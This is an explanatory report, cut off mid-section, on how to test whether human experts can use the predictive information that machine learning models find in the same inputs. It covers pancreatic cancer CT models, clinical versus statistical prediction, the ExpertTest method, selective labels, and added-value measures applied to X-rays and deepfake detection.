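# Can experts extract the predictive information a machine learning model finds in the same inputs, and how can the gap be tested?

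## What is being asked, and why a higher score does not settle it

Machine learning models now predict many outcomes better than skilled people given the same image, record or text. If the comparison is fair, the material holds predictive information that those people are not using, though they might be able to. A radiologist might find the missing sign after another ten minutes of looking, after a month of training, or never. Whether experts could use the information matters to anyone deciding whether to train them or give them a model's output, and to anyone whose job is to check a model's predictions. In this report, the inputs are everything about a case that the expert and the model both receive before they predict. The outcome is the fact they are predicting, which someone has to establish independently of both.

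Pancreatic cancer is a recent example. Doctors usually find it too late to cure, partly because an early tumour may leave no obvious mark on a scan. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (*Gut*, 2026) tested REDMOD, a model that searches ordinary abdominal CT scans for signs of the disease before diagnosis. The test set contained 493 scans, 63 of them from people later diagnosed with the cancer. The model flagged 73.0% of those 63, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 38.9%.

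Ajit Goenka of the Mayo Clinic, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News (*AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*) that "the relevant information exists below the threshold of human visual perception". That may be why the two percentages differ, but at least five other explanations would also account for them. In the table, a cue is any feature of the inputs that is statistically related to the outcome.

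| Possible cause | What it would mean for the radiologists | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | They would have found the sign on a longer look | More time and rereading |
| Inconsistency | The same radiologist would call the same scan differently on another day | Averaging several readings, or a fixed rule |
| Badly weighed cues | They notice the sign but make too much or too little of it | Statistical weights, or feedback on outcomes |
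| Missing experience | They could see the sign, but nobody has taught them that it predicts cancer | Teaching on scans with known outcomes |
| A signal the eye cannot register | A scan with the sign and a scan without it look the same to them | Image processing that makes the sign visible, or the model's output |
| A flaw in the comparison | Some or all of the gap is an artefact | A better comparison |

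Giving readers more time is the easiest remedy to offer, but it addresses the fewest causes of the gap. It helps readers who were hurried. It helps inconsistent readers only to the extent that rereading evens out their errors, and it may do nothing for someone who can't see a difference between the two scans. Declaring a sign invisible without trying to teach it is an equally serious mistake, because the hospital gives up a skill its staff could have had. Several causes can also operate at once, so the useful question is usually how much of the gap each one accounts for.

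### Base rate, Brier score and AUC

The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. In the REDMOD test set it was 63 out of 493, or 12.8%. Anyone who called every scan clear would have been right 87% of the time but missed every cancer, so the percentage of correct calls is a poor measure of performance here.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate. At its default setting, REDMOD clears 81.1% of people without cancer, so in the test set it flagged about 46 future patients and 81 healthy people. At the same rates, in a group of 10,000 people of whom 1% will develop the disease, it would flag 73 future patients and about 1,870 others. The share of flags that are correct would fall from more than one in three to less than one in 25. The 1% is an illustration, but Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that cancers were more common in the test set than in a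 real high-risk group, and that nobody has yet tested the model at the true rate.

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they state their true belief. This report uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If a doctor believes a patient's risk is 30% and says 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Rounding down to zero raises it to 0.30, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when q = p.

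A model can rank people well and still give badly wrong probabilities, and AUC measures only the ranking. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two patients score 0.8 and 0.4 and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the patient has the higher score in five of the six patient-and-healthy pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.83, close to REDMOD's 0.82. Halving all five scores leaves the AUC unchanged but worsens the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.22, because the forecasts for the two patients are now much too low.

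The baseline for the Brier score is the score of someone who knows only the base rate. On the REDMOD set, predicting 12.8% for every scan scores 0.11. The predictive value of a signal is how much the best possible use of it would improve on that score. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the value of information in this way, as the payoff to an ideal user of the signal minus the payoff to someone who knows only the base rate. They criticise much of the research on people working with AI for scoring decisions after the fact without estimating what anyone could have achieved with the information available at the time. The score gap is the predictive value of the model's output minus that of the expert's judgement, on the same cases.

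### What the pancreas comparison leaves open

Sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader catches, depends partly on what the reader can see and partly on how readily they flag a scan as suspicious. Comparing REDMOD's 73.0% with the radiologists' 38.9% mixes the two. Suppose REDMOD's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for future patients and one for everybody else, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.82. If the threshold is raised until the model catches only 38.9% of the cancers, it will clear about 94% of the healthy scans. A radiologist with those two figures would be separating the groups as well as the model does, but would flag scans less readily.

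GI & Hepatology News reports that the radiologists had the higher specificity (the share of healthy people cleared) in some comparisons, so caution may well explain part of the difference. The problem is common. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributed the differences between doctors and diagnostic formulas to their using different thresholds for a positive case.

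A difference in decision threshold can't explain every such result. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, describes a study of PANDA, a model that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans made without contrast dye. The model beat the average radiologist by 34.1% in sensitivity and by 6.3% in specificity. Moving the threshold improves one of those figures and worsens the other, so a shortfall on both needs another explanation.

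The choice of cases also put the radiologists at a disadvantage. REDMOD's developers used scans from a total of 219 people with cancer to train and test the model, and radiologists had read all of those scans as clear, according to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*. These cases are suitable for testing whether a model can catch cancers that clinics miss, but they bias a comparison of who gets more out of a scan, because every case was one a radiologist had already missed and none was chosen because the model had missed it.

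The result also doesn't show that the signal is invisible to radiologists. The researchers call a cancer visually occult when experts find no mass even on a second look, but searching for a mass is different from searching for a change in texture. The two radiologists in the study flagged 39% of the scans with these occult cancers. Some of those hits will have been luck, but if the radiologists' false-alarm rate was below the model's 19%, they were detecting some sign of cancer.

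Two radiologists are also a very small sample of the profession, and the most striking result, 68.0% against 23.0% for scans more than two years before diagnosis, rests on a small number of patients. The size of the gap also varies between studies. Physician's Weekly reported on an earlier test with scans a median of 386 days before diagnosis, in which the best model reached an AUC of 0.98 and the median radiologist 0.66. Agreement among the radiologists was only fair. Readers who disagree about the same scan can't all be using the same information correctly, so inconsistency or differences in skill must account for some of that gap. In PANORAMA, a benchmark on scans with contrast dye that included 68 radiologists from 12 countries, the model led by 0.92 to 0.88. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but any one of these studies alone would give a misleading idea of how far behind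 radiologists are.

Even in a perfectly fair comparison, an algorithm can outscore an expert who has information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two unrelated quantities, X and U. The algorithm receives only X and predicts X. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is above or below average, and so predicts the sum of two values that are each +1 or −1.

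If X and U are normally distributed and X is spread three times as widely as U, the algorithm's average squared error is 1.0 and the expert's is about 5.6. Dropping the expert because of that score would lose useful information, because someone who has both predictions can work out from the expert's whether U was high or low, and so cut the error to about 0.36. This improvement is the expert's added value, which is what a signal contributes when someone combines it in the best possible way with a judgement already made. A model can likewise score worse than an expert and still contain information the expert has missed.

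Alur and colleagues found a real example in a hospital emergency department. A standard risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients appeared to contain information that the score lacked.

### Seventy years of comparing experts with formulas

Researchers compared experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess rated 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 background factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

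The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By clinical he meant a judgement that a person reaches informally, in the head; by statistical, one that comes out of an equation or a table. In every comparison the statistical method did at least as well, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. (Meehl had originally credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics were faulty and it should have counted as a tie.)

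The 1996 article also summarised a much larger meta-analysis, of 136 studies on health and human behaviour. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. Only a sizeable difference, such as 60% correct against 50%, counted as more accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which published the full analysis, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues analysed 92 effect sizes from 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In the most stringent group of studies, which supplied 48 of those effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

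So the advantage of formulas is modest on average but very dependable. It is more impressive because the formula had no information that the clinician lacked in any of the 136 studies, and in most of them the clinician had more. In a 1943 comparison by Sarbin, an equation predicted college grades from an aptitude test score and a high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

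These experts can't have lost because they lacked information, and they can hardly have lost because they failed to perceive it. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, single out Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them, and the classic studies mostly tested the combining. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, for example, both the statistical scale and the psychiatric staff relied on human judgement. Wittman's scale added up 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, many of them the sort of impression that psychiatrists formed every day. Pooled over all 343 patients, the results that Grove and Meehl reproduce come to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the staff.

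Current models gather the evidence as well as combine it. REDMOD outlines the pancreas by itself and computes 40 measures of its texture. Nine-tenths of these come from the image after a wavelet filter, a mathematical operation that separates fine patterns from coarse ones. Without the filter, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Radiologists do not rate these features, and the model can use them even if no medical textbook has described them. When such a model beats an expert, the expert may have combined the evidence badly, as Meehl's clinicians did, or may never have perceived it in the image. Based on the older literature, the first explanation probably accounts for part of almost any gap, but there is very little evidence there about the second. Grove and Meehl found that experience and training made almost no difference to how clinicians fared against formulas, but clinicians can work for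 years without finding out which of their predictions came true.

### The order of the tests

The possible causes need to be tested in a particular order, because most of the later tests mean little until the earlier causes have been dealt with. The investigator first gives the expert and the model the same inputs. Otherwise private information, meaning anything that only one side knows about a case, will be mistaken for skill. The investigator can then measure how much the model's output adds to the expert's judgement and how well the expert does unaided, and then estimate what the same expert would achieve with unlimited time and rereading. The next step is to remove the inconsistency from the expert's judgements. Any remaining gap may come from missing experience or from a signal the eye cannot register, and tests of perception can help to tell those apart.

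Teaching then shows whether experts can learn to use what the model found, provided they are tested on new cases without the model. Showing them the model's output while they judge needs a separate trial, because experts can improve simply by copying the answer. These results show what share of the original gap each remedy closes. The last and most difficult case is when a person has to judge a model's answer with no independent way to check it.

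## Giving the expert and the model the same inputs

An expert and a model often have different information, which can make a comparison of their predictions misleading. For example, an emergency doctor may learn from talking to a patient that he takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. If the hospital's record doesn't mention them, the doctor has private information that a model trained on the record can't use.

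If the expert and the model have different inputs, the comparison favors whichever has the extra information. Information from outside the record raises the expert's score, which may hide the fact that the model uses the record better than she does. If the model has the extra information, the gap looks too large because it includes information the expert never saw.

### Extra information on the model's side

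A model may analyse a scan at full resolution while the radiologists in the study look at a reduced copy. It may also receive the file's metadata, such as the date, the scanner and the hospital department. Even without metadata, a marker in the corner or the typical contrast of one machine can show where the image came from. Any of these cues can become a shortcut, which predicts the outcome because of how the data were collected rather than because of the disease.

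In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that neural networks could tell almost perfectly which of two hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. That information could help predict pneumonia, because about 34% of the X-rays from one system showed it, against about 1% from the other. Sorting the pooled X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both systems reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

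A radiologist given the same image files would technically have had the same clues about which hospital each X-ray came from. But she wouldn't have known that a third of one hospital's X-rays showed pneumonia, which the network could learn from its training data. So giving both the same pixels doesn't always give them the same information. The investigator can tell the radiologist where each image came from and how common the disease is there, or can compare the radiologist and the network separately within each hospital.

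Information that only the model receives is fairly easy to remove, because the investigator controls the model's inputs. She can delete the metadata, mask the markers and run the model on the reduced copies that the radiologists saw. If its score drops sharply on those copies, part of the original gap came from the model having better images.

### Extra information on the expert's side

In a reader study, several experts judge the same cases under controlled conditions, so the investigator can withhold the patient's history from everyone. Many comparisons instead use past decisions, in which the doctor may have already relied on unrecorded information, such as a conversation with the patient. Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test, ExpertTest, to detect whether such decisions drew on anything outside the recorded inputs.

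Suppose two patients have identical records. The doctor admits the first and sends the second home, and only the first goes on to bleed badly. If the doctor used only the records, she was equally likely to have made the opposite choice. She may have admitted the right patient by luck in one such pair, but luck is a poor explanation if she does so in dozens of them.

The test works as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are as similar as possible, starting with the closest pair and using each case only once. Call the number of pairs L.
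2. Score the expert's real predictions on these cases, for instance by counting the errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions, leaving the inputs and outcomes where they are. Then score the shuffled predictions.
4. Repeat the shuffling K times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled predictions scored better than the real ones, settling ties by a coin toss. This share is, in effect, the p-value: the chance that an expert using only the recorded inputs would have done this well.

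The null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction and the outcome are independent once the inputs are known. A small p-value is evidence that she used information outside the recorded inputs, which no algorithm restricted to those inputs could supply. Skill in weighing the recorded inputs can't explain the result, because she has nothing to weigh differently when two records are identical. Inconsistency can't explain it either, because random variation in her judgements would not be correlated with the outcomes.

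### Emergency doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine characteristics, including haemoglobin, blood pressure and fainting. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

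The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes. The table gives each rule's sensitivity (the share of those patients it admits) and specificity (the share of the others it sends home).

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
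|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Following the guideline (second row) would have avoided roughly 190 unnecessary admissions but sent home about 15 more patients who turned out to need care. The guideline would therefore have made more correct decisions than the physicians did, though whether that makes the score more accurate depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

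They nevertheless passed ExpertTest. The p-value was 0.061 with 100 pairs, 0.003 with 250, and below 0.001 with 500 or more.

The first of these results can be checked by hand. In 94 of the 100 pairs, swapping the decisions changed nothing, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other six, the physicians were right five times and wrong once. If they had no extra knowledge, each of these six pairs would be a coin flip, and they would get all six right with probability 1/64 and exactly five right with probability 6/64. Counting half of the ties, the p-value is 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.0625, and the researchers' 1,000 random shuffles came very close to that. With 1,000 pairs, swapping made a difference in 44, and the physicians were right in 42 of those. This is strong evidence that they knew something extra, although it comes from a small minority of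 the patients. The p-value doesn't measure how useful the extra knowledge was.

Rounding could explain this result, because the score converts haemoglobin and three other measurements into a few broad bands, while the physicians could see the exact values. Alur and colleagues repeated the test with patients matched on the original measurements. No two patients matched exactly any longer, but the p-value was still 0.005 with 250 pairs and below 0.001 with 500 or more.

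A harder problem is that admitting a patient can affect the recorded outcome. Specialists perform urgent procedures on patients who are in the hospital, so an admitted patient may be more likely to have one than an identical patient at home. The researchers also couldn't see whether discharged patients later went to a hospital outside the system, so any who did would have counted as correct discharges. Both effects would make the physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that the risk of missing outcomes is limited, because emergency physicians decide who is admitted, gastrointestinal specialists usually decide who needs a procedure, and most return visits appear in the data. But they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes. The physicians very probably did have information beyond the nine characteristics, though this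 test alone can't prove it.

### When the pairs don't match

Suppose one patient in a pair has slightly lower haemoglobin than the other. She is at greater risk, and a doctor who relies only on the record is more likely to admit her. Swapping the two decisions will then tend to make the fit worse, so imperfectly matched pairs can make the test wrongly suggest that the doctor had information outside the record.

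Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three inputs and an expert who used only those inputs, so any rejection was a mistake. The test should have rejected 5% of the time, but it rejected every time when they paired all 500 cases.

They also proved a limit on the error. If the investigator rejects at level α, the chance of a false rejection is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1).

Here ε measures the worst mismatch among the pairs. For each pair, it compares 50% with the true probability that an expert using only the inputs would have given the two predictions in the observed order rather than the reverse. With identical inputs, ε is zero and the middle term disappears. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.001 can add as much as 0.095 to the false-alarm rate, and an ε of 0.01 can add as much as 0.63, which makes the guarantee worthless. Investigators can't calculate ε without making assumptions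 about how the expert decides, so in practice they have to check how much the inputs differ within each pair. In the bleeding study, all the pairs matched on the nine banded characteristics except when the researchers used every available patient. In that case, 265 of the 1,808 pairs didn't match.

Good matches become scarce quickly as the number of inputs grows. In the setting Alur and colleagues analyse, halving the distance between paired cases takes about 2^d times as many cases, where d is the number of inputs, so nine inputs would take about 512 times as many. A CT scan contains millions of values, so no hospital will have two scans that match closely enough.

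An investigator can instead pair cases that received the same prediction from the model, but this tests a different claim. A low p-value would then show that the expert knows something missing from the model's output, which she might have got from the scan itself. For the bleeding patients, pairing on the Glasgow-Blatchford score alone gave much the same results as pairing on its nine components.

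A high p-value also calls for caution, because the expert may have no useful private information or the sample may be too small to reveal it. In another simulation, the recorded inputs were useless, so any success had to come from private information. With 1,200 cases, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly. With 200 cases, the expert had to order about 75% correctly for the same chance of detection.

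### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

Giving the expert and the model the same inputs doesn't make the comparison fair if outcomes are missing for a biased selection of cases. Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in 2018 when they compared New York City judges with a model that predicted what defendants would do if released before trial. Researchers can find out whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that human decisions determine which outcomes researchers observe, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

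Suppose 100 defendants have the same record. A judge jails 40 of them because something she notices in the courtroom worries her. Of the 60 she releases, 12 fail to return. If half of the jailed group would also have failed to return, the true rate for defendants with this record is 32%, but a model trained on the released defendants would predict 20%. Testing the model on other released defendants would confirm the 20%, even though the rate is 50% among the jailed defendants, whom the model's advice might set free.

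Most standard statistical corrections for biased samples give extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the experts have no private information. One reason is that if every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to give extra weight to. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing data. That may be sensible for building a model, but not for comparing the model with the experts, because it assumes that the experts are right wherever they agree.

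Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. Their defendants are alike on average. The investigator takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and lets the model pick the 10 riskiest to jail, leaving 80 released defendants on each side. If fewer of the model's 80 fail to return to court, the model chose the extra 10 better than the stricter judge did. The method provides no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

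In the researchers' simulations, using the model's ranking could have cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 40% without more crime. Both policies would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the estimates rest partly on assumptions about how those people would have behaved. Judges may also have other aims. If a judge jails a defendant because she fears he will be violent, scoring her on court attendance would wrongly treat her decision as a prediction that he wouldn't come back to court.

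### Learning from patients instead of from experts

Many medical models are trained on experts' opinions because those are what hospitals have on file. According to US National Academies slides on knee pain, X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation are easy to find, but X-rays with the patient's experience of pain are much harder to find. A comparison that treats the radiologist's grade as the correct answer can't show that the model found something the radiologist missed, because it would count that finding as an error.

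Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, using scores from 0 to 100 based on the patients' answers to a questionnaire. The X-rays came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and the researchers set aside 1,295 of those people for testing. Radiologists had graded each knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Among the test patients, the network explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the radiologists' grade explained 10%. The researchers had first converted each grade into the pain score it best predicted, so the different scales don't explain the difference.

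The network's bigger advantage was in explaining the difference in pain between groups of patients. Black patients reported pain that was 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the difference by only 9%, to 9.7 points, which suggested that its causes lay mostly outside the knee, in stress for example. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. A similar network trained to predict the grade reproduced the radiologists' grades closely, but a network trained this way will also lack any information about pain that the grade lacks.

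The network could still have relied on a shortcut, such as differences between the five sites where patients enrolled. Pierson and colleagues retrained it five times, each time leaving out one site and testing on it. On average, it still explained 13% of the variation in pain. It also predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, so its predictions didn't depend only on which group a patient belonged to.

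The researchers also checked whether the network had merely reweighted signs that radiologists already record, such as bony spurs and narrowing of the joint. Adjusting for 19 recorded measures barely changed the link between the network's output and pain, which suggests that the network used something in the image that the standard measures omit. However, radiologists had scored most of these measures only in people who developed clear osteoarthritis at some point, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. The adjustment would therefore have missed mild signs that a radiologist could have seen.

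The radiologists graded damage to the joint, and the researchers then tested how well that grade predicted pain. Nobody asked the radiologists to predict pain, so the results don't measure how well they can do it. A fair comparison would give radiologists the same X-rays and ask them how much pain each patient reports. The study does show that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, but it can't show whether radiologists would be able to find it.

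### Checklist

Before comparing scores, an investigator should be able to answer these questions.

- What exactly did each side receive for each case, including the resolution, the metadata, earlier scans and the patient's history?
- Did the experts know the base rate, and where each case came from? A model can learn both from its training data.
- Does the model keep its lead on the experts' copies of the images, with markers and metadata removed, and at a site it has never seen?
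- If the experts' judgements come from past decisions, what could they have known that nobody wrote down? Where close matches exist, run ExpertTest and report the number of pairs, how many were identical and how far apart the others were.
- Who or what established the outcome? If it was another expert's opinion, the comparison can show agreement with experts but not an advantage over them.
- Were the experts trying to predict that outcome, or have their answers to another question been reused?
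- For which cases is the outcome missing, and did an expert's decision cause it to be missing?
- Could the expert's decision have changed the outcome, for instance by making a procedure more likely?

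## Measuring the information the model uses and the expert does not

When an expert and a model judge the same cases from the same inputs and the model scores better, the model's added value is a better measure of what the expert missed than the difference between their scores. Added value is how much better someone can predict the outcomes with both the expert's judgement and the model's output than with the expert's judgement alone. The score difference understates what the expert missed whenever the expert noticed things that the model didn't.

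Guo and colleagues define both predictive value and added value using one quantity, R(V). This is the average score of an ideal user who sees a signal V, knows how often each outcome occurs with each value of V, and makes the best decision she can with that knowledge. R(∅) is her average score when she has no signal and knows only the base rate.

- Predictive value of V = R(V) − R(∅)
- Added value of V to a judgement D = R(D and V) − R(D)

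Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the same two definitions in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They also point out that with squared error, a signal's predictive value is how much it reduces the variance of the outcome. The percentages of pain explained in the knee study are essentially predictive values divided by the total variance.

### A worked example

An expert and a model each answer yes or no for 1,000 cases, of which 200 are positive.

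| Expert | Model | Cases | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| No | Yes | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 150 | 90 | 60% |

Someone who knows only the base rate forecasts 20% for every case and gets a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Someone who also sees the expert's answers does best to forecast 12% when the expert says no, since 90 of those 750 cases are positive, and 44% when she says yes, since 110 of those 250 are positive. This lowers the Brier score to 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.1408. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the model's answers and for both together.

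| What the ideal user sees | Brier score | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.1600 | 0 |
| Expert's answer | 0.1408 | 0.0192 |
| Model's answer | 0.1214 | 0.0386 |
| Both answers | 0.1165 | 0.0435 |

The model adds 0.0435 − 0.0192 = 0.0243 to the expert's judgement, and the expert adds 0.0435 − 0.0386 = 0.0049 to the model's. The gap between their scores is 0.0386 − 0.0192 = 0.0194, about a fifth less than 0.0243. The difference between those two figures always equals what the expert adds to the model. An expert and a model with identical scores could therefore each lack a lot of predictive information that the other uses.

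The table also shows that about three-fifths of the model's added value comes from cases where the expert said no, because the model separates 150 of them with a 40% risk from 600 with a 5% risk. But the figure doesn't show why she missed this difference. If she is inconsistent, part of the 0.0243 is information she would have used on another day.

### Estimating added value from data

With only four combinations of answers, counting is enough. When the signals are probabilities, images or text, Guo and colleagues fit a statistical model to estimate what the ideal user would believe:

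1. Fit a rule that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement alone.
2. Fit another that predicts it from the judgement and the signal together.
3. Apply both rules to new cases and choose the best decision given each prediction. With the Brier score, that means stating the predicted probability.
4. Score both sets of decisions against the outcomes. The average difference is the added value.

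Their printed algorithm fits and scores the rules on the same cases, but a footnote tells users to cross-validate, which means scoring each case with rules fitted to other cases. This is essential because a meaningless score can appear predictive on the cases it was fitted to. With 100 different levels and the 1,000 cases above, such a score would appear to have a predictive value of about 0.016, nearly as much as the expert's judgement really has, but it would have none on new cases.

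Fitting a rule to the expert's yes-or-no judgements, instead of treating them as forecasts, helps her score. If a yes counted as a forecast of 100% and a no as 0%, her Brier score would be 0.23 and the model's 0.20, both worse than the 0.16 from forecasting the base rate for every case. The fitted rule treats her answers as evidence, so overconfidence doesn't worsen her score as long as her answers still separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones.

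This measurement counts only the expert's information that changed her recorded answer. An expert who privately thinks one patient is at 5% risk and another at 30% may write "no" for both. If the model reports an exact percentage, some of its added value may be information the expert had but could not record on the form. Investigators can avoid this by asking experts for a probability.

### Chest X-rays and blood tests

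Guo and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays from a teaching hospital in Boston. They used two blood tests, NT-proBNP and troponin, to establish the outcome, cardiac dysfunction, so it didn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. They fine-tuned five image models on 12,228 X-rays and tested them on 12,229 others. The weakest model, Inception v3, reached an AUC of 0.76.

The researchers took the radiologists' judgements from reports already on file, using a rule-based program to label each report positive, negative or uncertain. They then calculated what an ideal user would gain from the labels and all five models' predictions together, and called this the total available value. Each model added at least 20% of that total beyond what the labels provided. The labels also added something to every model, perhaps because the radiologists knew things about the patients that the images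 don't show.

Some of the 20% must come from the way the study compared radiologists with models. The radiologists were describing images, and nobody had asked them to predict a blood test. The program then reduced each report to one of three labels, while the models gave probabilities for the exact outcome being scored. The study's design gives no way to measure how much this mismatch contributed, so the result doesn't show that radiologists overlook a fifth of what an X-ray shows about the heart. A sixth, better model could also raise the total, so the total doesn't include everything in the X-ray. The result does justify a proper reader study, in which radiologists would give a probability of cardiac dysfunction for each image.

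### Deepfake videos

The other analysis makes a fairer comparison, because people answered the same question as the model. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, showed members of the public videos, some of which were deepfakes (videos manipulated by a machine). Participants stated how confident they were that each video was fake, from 0% to 100%, then saw a leading detection model's prediction and could revise their answer.

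Guo and colleagues reanalysed these answers with the Brier score. They defined the total available value as what an ideal user would gain from the people's first answers, the model's predictions, the revised answers and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The model's predictions alone would give this user about 65% of that total, the first answers alone about 15%, and the revised answers alone about 30%, less than half as much as the model's predictions.

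People and the model were about equally accurate, though. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives Groh and colleagues' results as 66% correct for people, 65% for the model and 73% for people with the model's help. Equally accurate detectors can still differ greatly in predictive value. Suppose half of the videos are fake. A detector that is right 65% of the time, with no indication of when, has a predictive value of 0.0225. Another detector is certain and correct about 30% of the videos and guesses on the rest. It is also right 65% of the time, but its predictive value is 0.075, more than three times as high, because it shows which answers to trust.

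The 65% share may still be too high. Thousands of people judged the same set of videos, and the model gives a video the same score whoever is watching. If there are few videos, almost every one will have its own score, and a fitted rule can simply memorise which scores belong to fakes. To prevent this, the investigator has to hold out whole videos when testing the rule. Holding out some of the answers about each video isn't enough. (There is also some confusion about the sample. Guo and colleagues give 5,524 participants, while *Diverse Misinformation* gives 9,492 for the experiment with the model's help. The two figures add up to the 15,016 people that Groh and colleagues report across two studies, so the 5,524 probably belongs to the other study.)

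The breakdown by feature is the most useful part of the analysis. Knowing whether a face flickered added more to people's judgements than to the model's predictions, which suggests that people were neglecting a cue the model already used. Knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin added more to the model's predictions than to people's judgements, so people were using information that the model wasn't. An investigator could apply the same breakdown to experts to decide which cues to teach, but only for cues that someone has thought of and labelled.

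The features' added values hardly changed when people had seen the model's prediction, apart from a slight improvement for flickering faces. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on the prediction without examining the evidence behind it. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later used added value as a training reward for a language model, to teach it to point out evidence that existing decisions don't reflect.

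### Information that an observer can use

It seems odd to say that a model's output adds information when the expert has the same inputs, because an ideal user could compute the output from those inputs herself. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that for such a user neither the model's prediction nor an explanation of it has any added value. The data processing inequality is a similar rule in classical information theory: no calculation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else.

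Both results assume an observer who can carry out any calculation, and no radiologist can. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to an observer. V is the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. It must allow her to ignore the input and state a fixed forecast. The definition has two parts:

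- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve when it predicts the outcome Y from the input X. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened.
- V-information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without the input.

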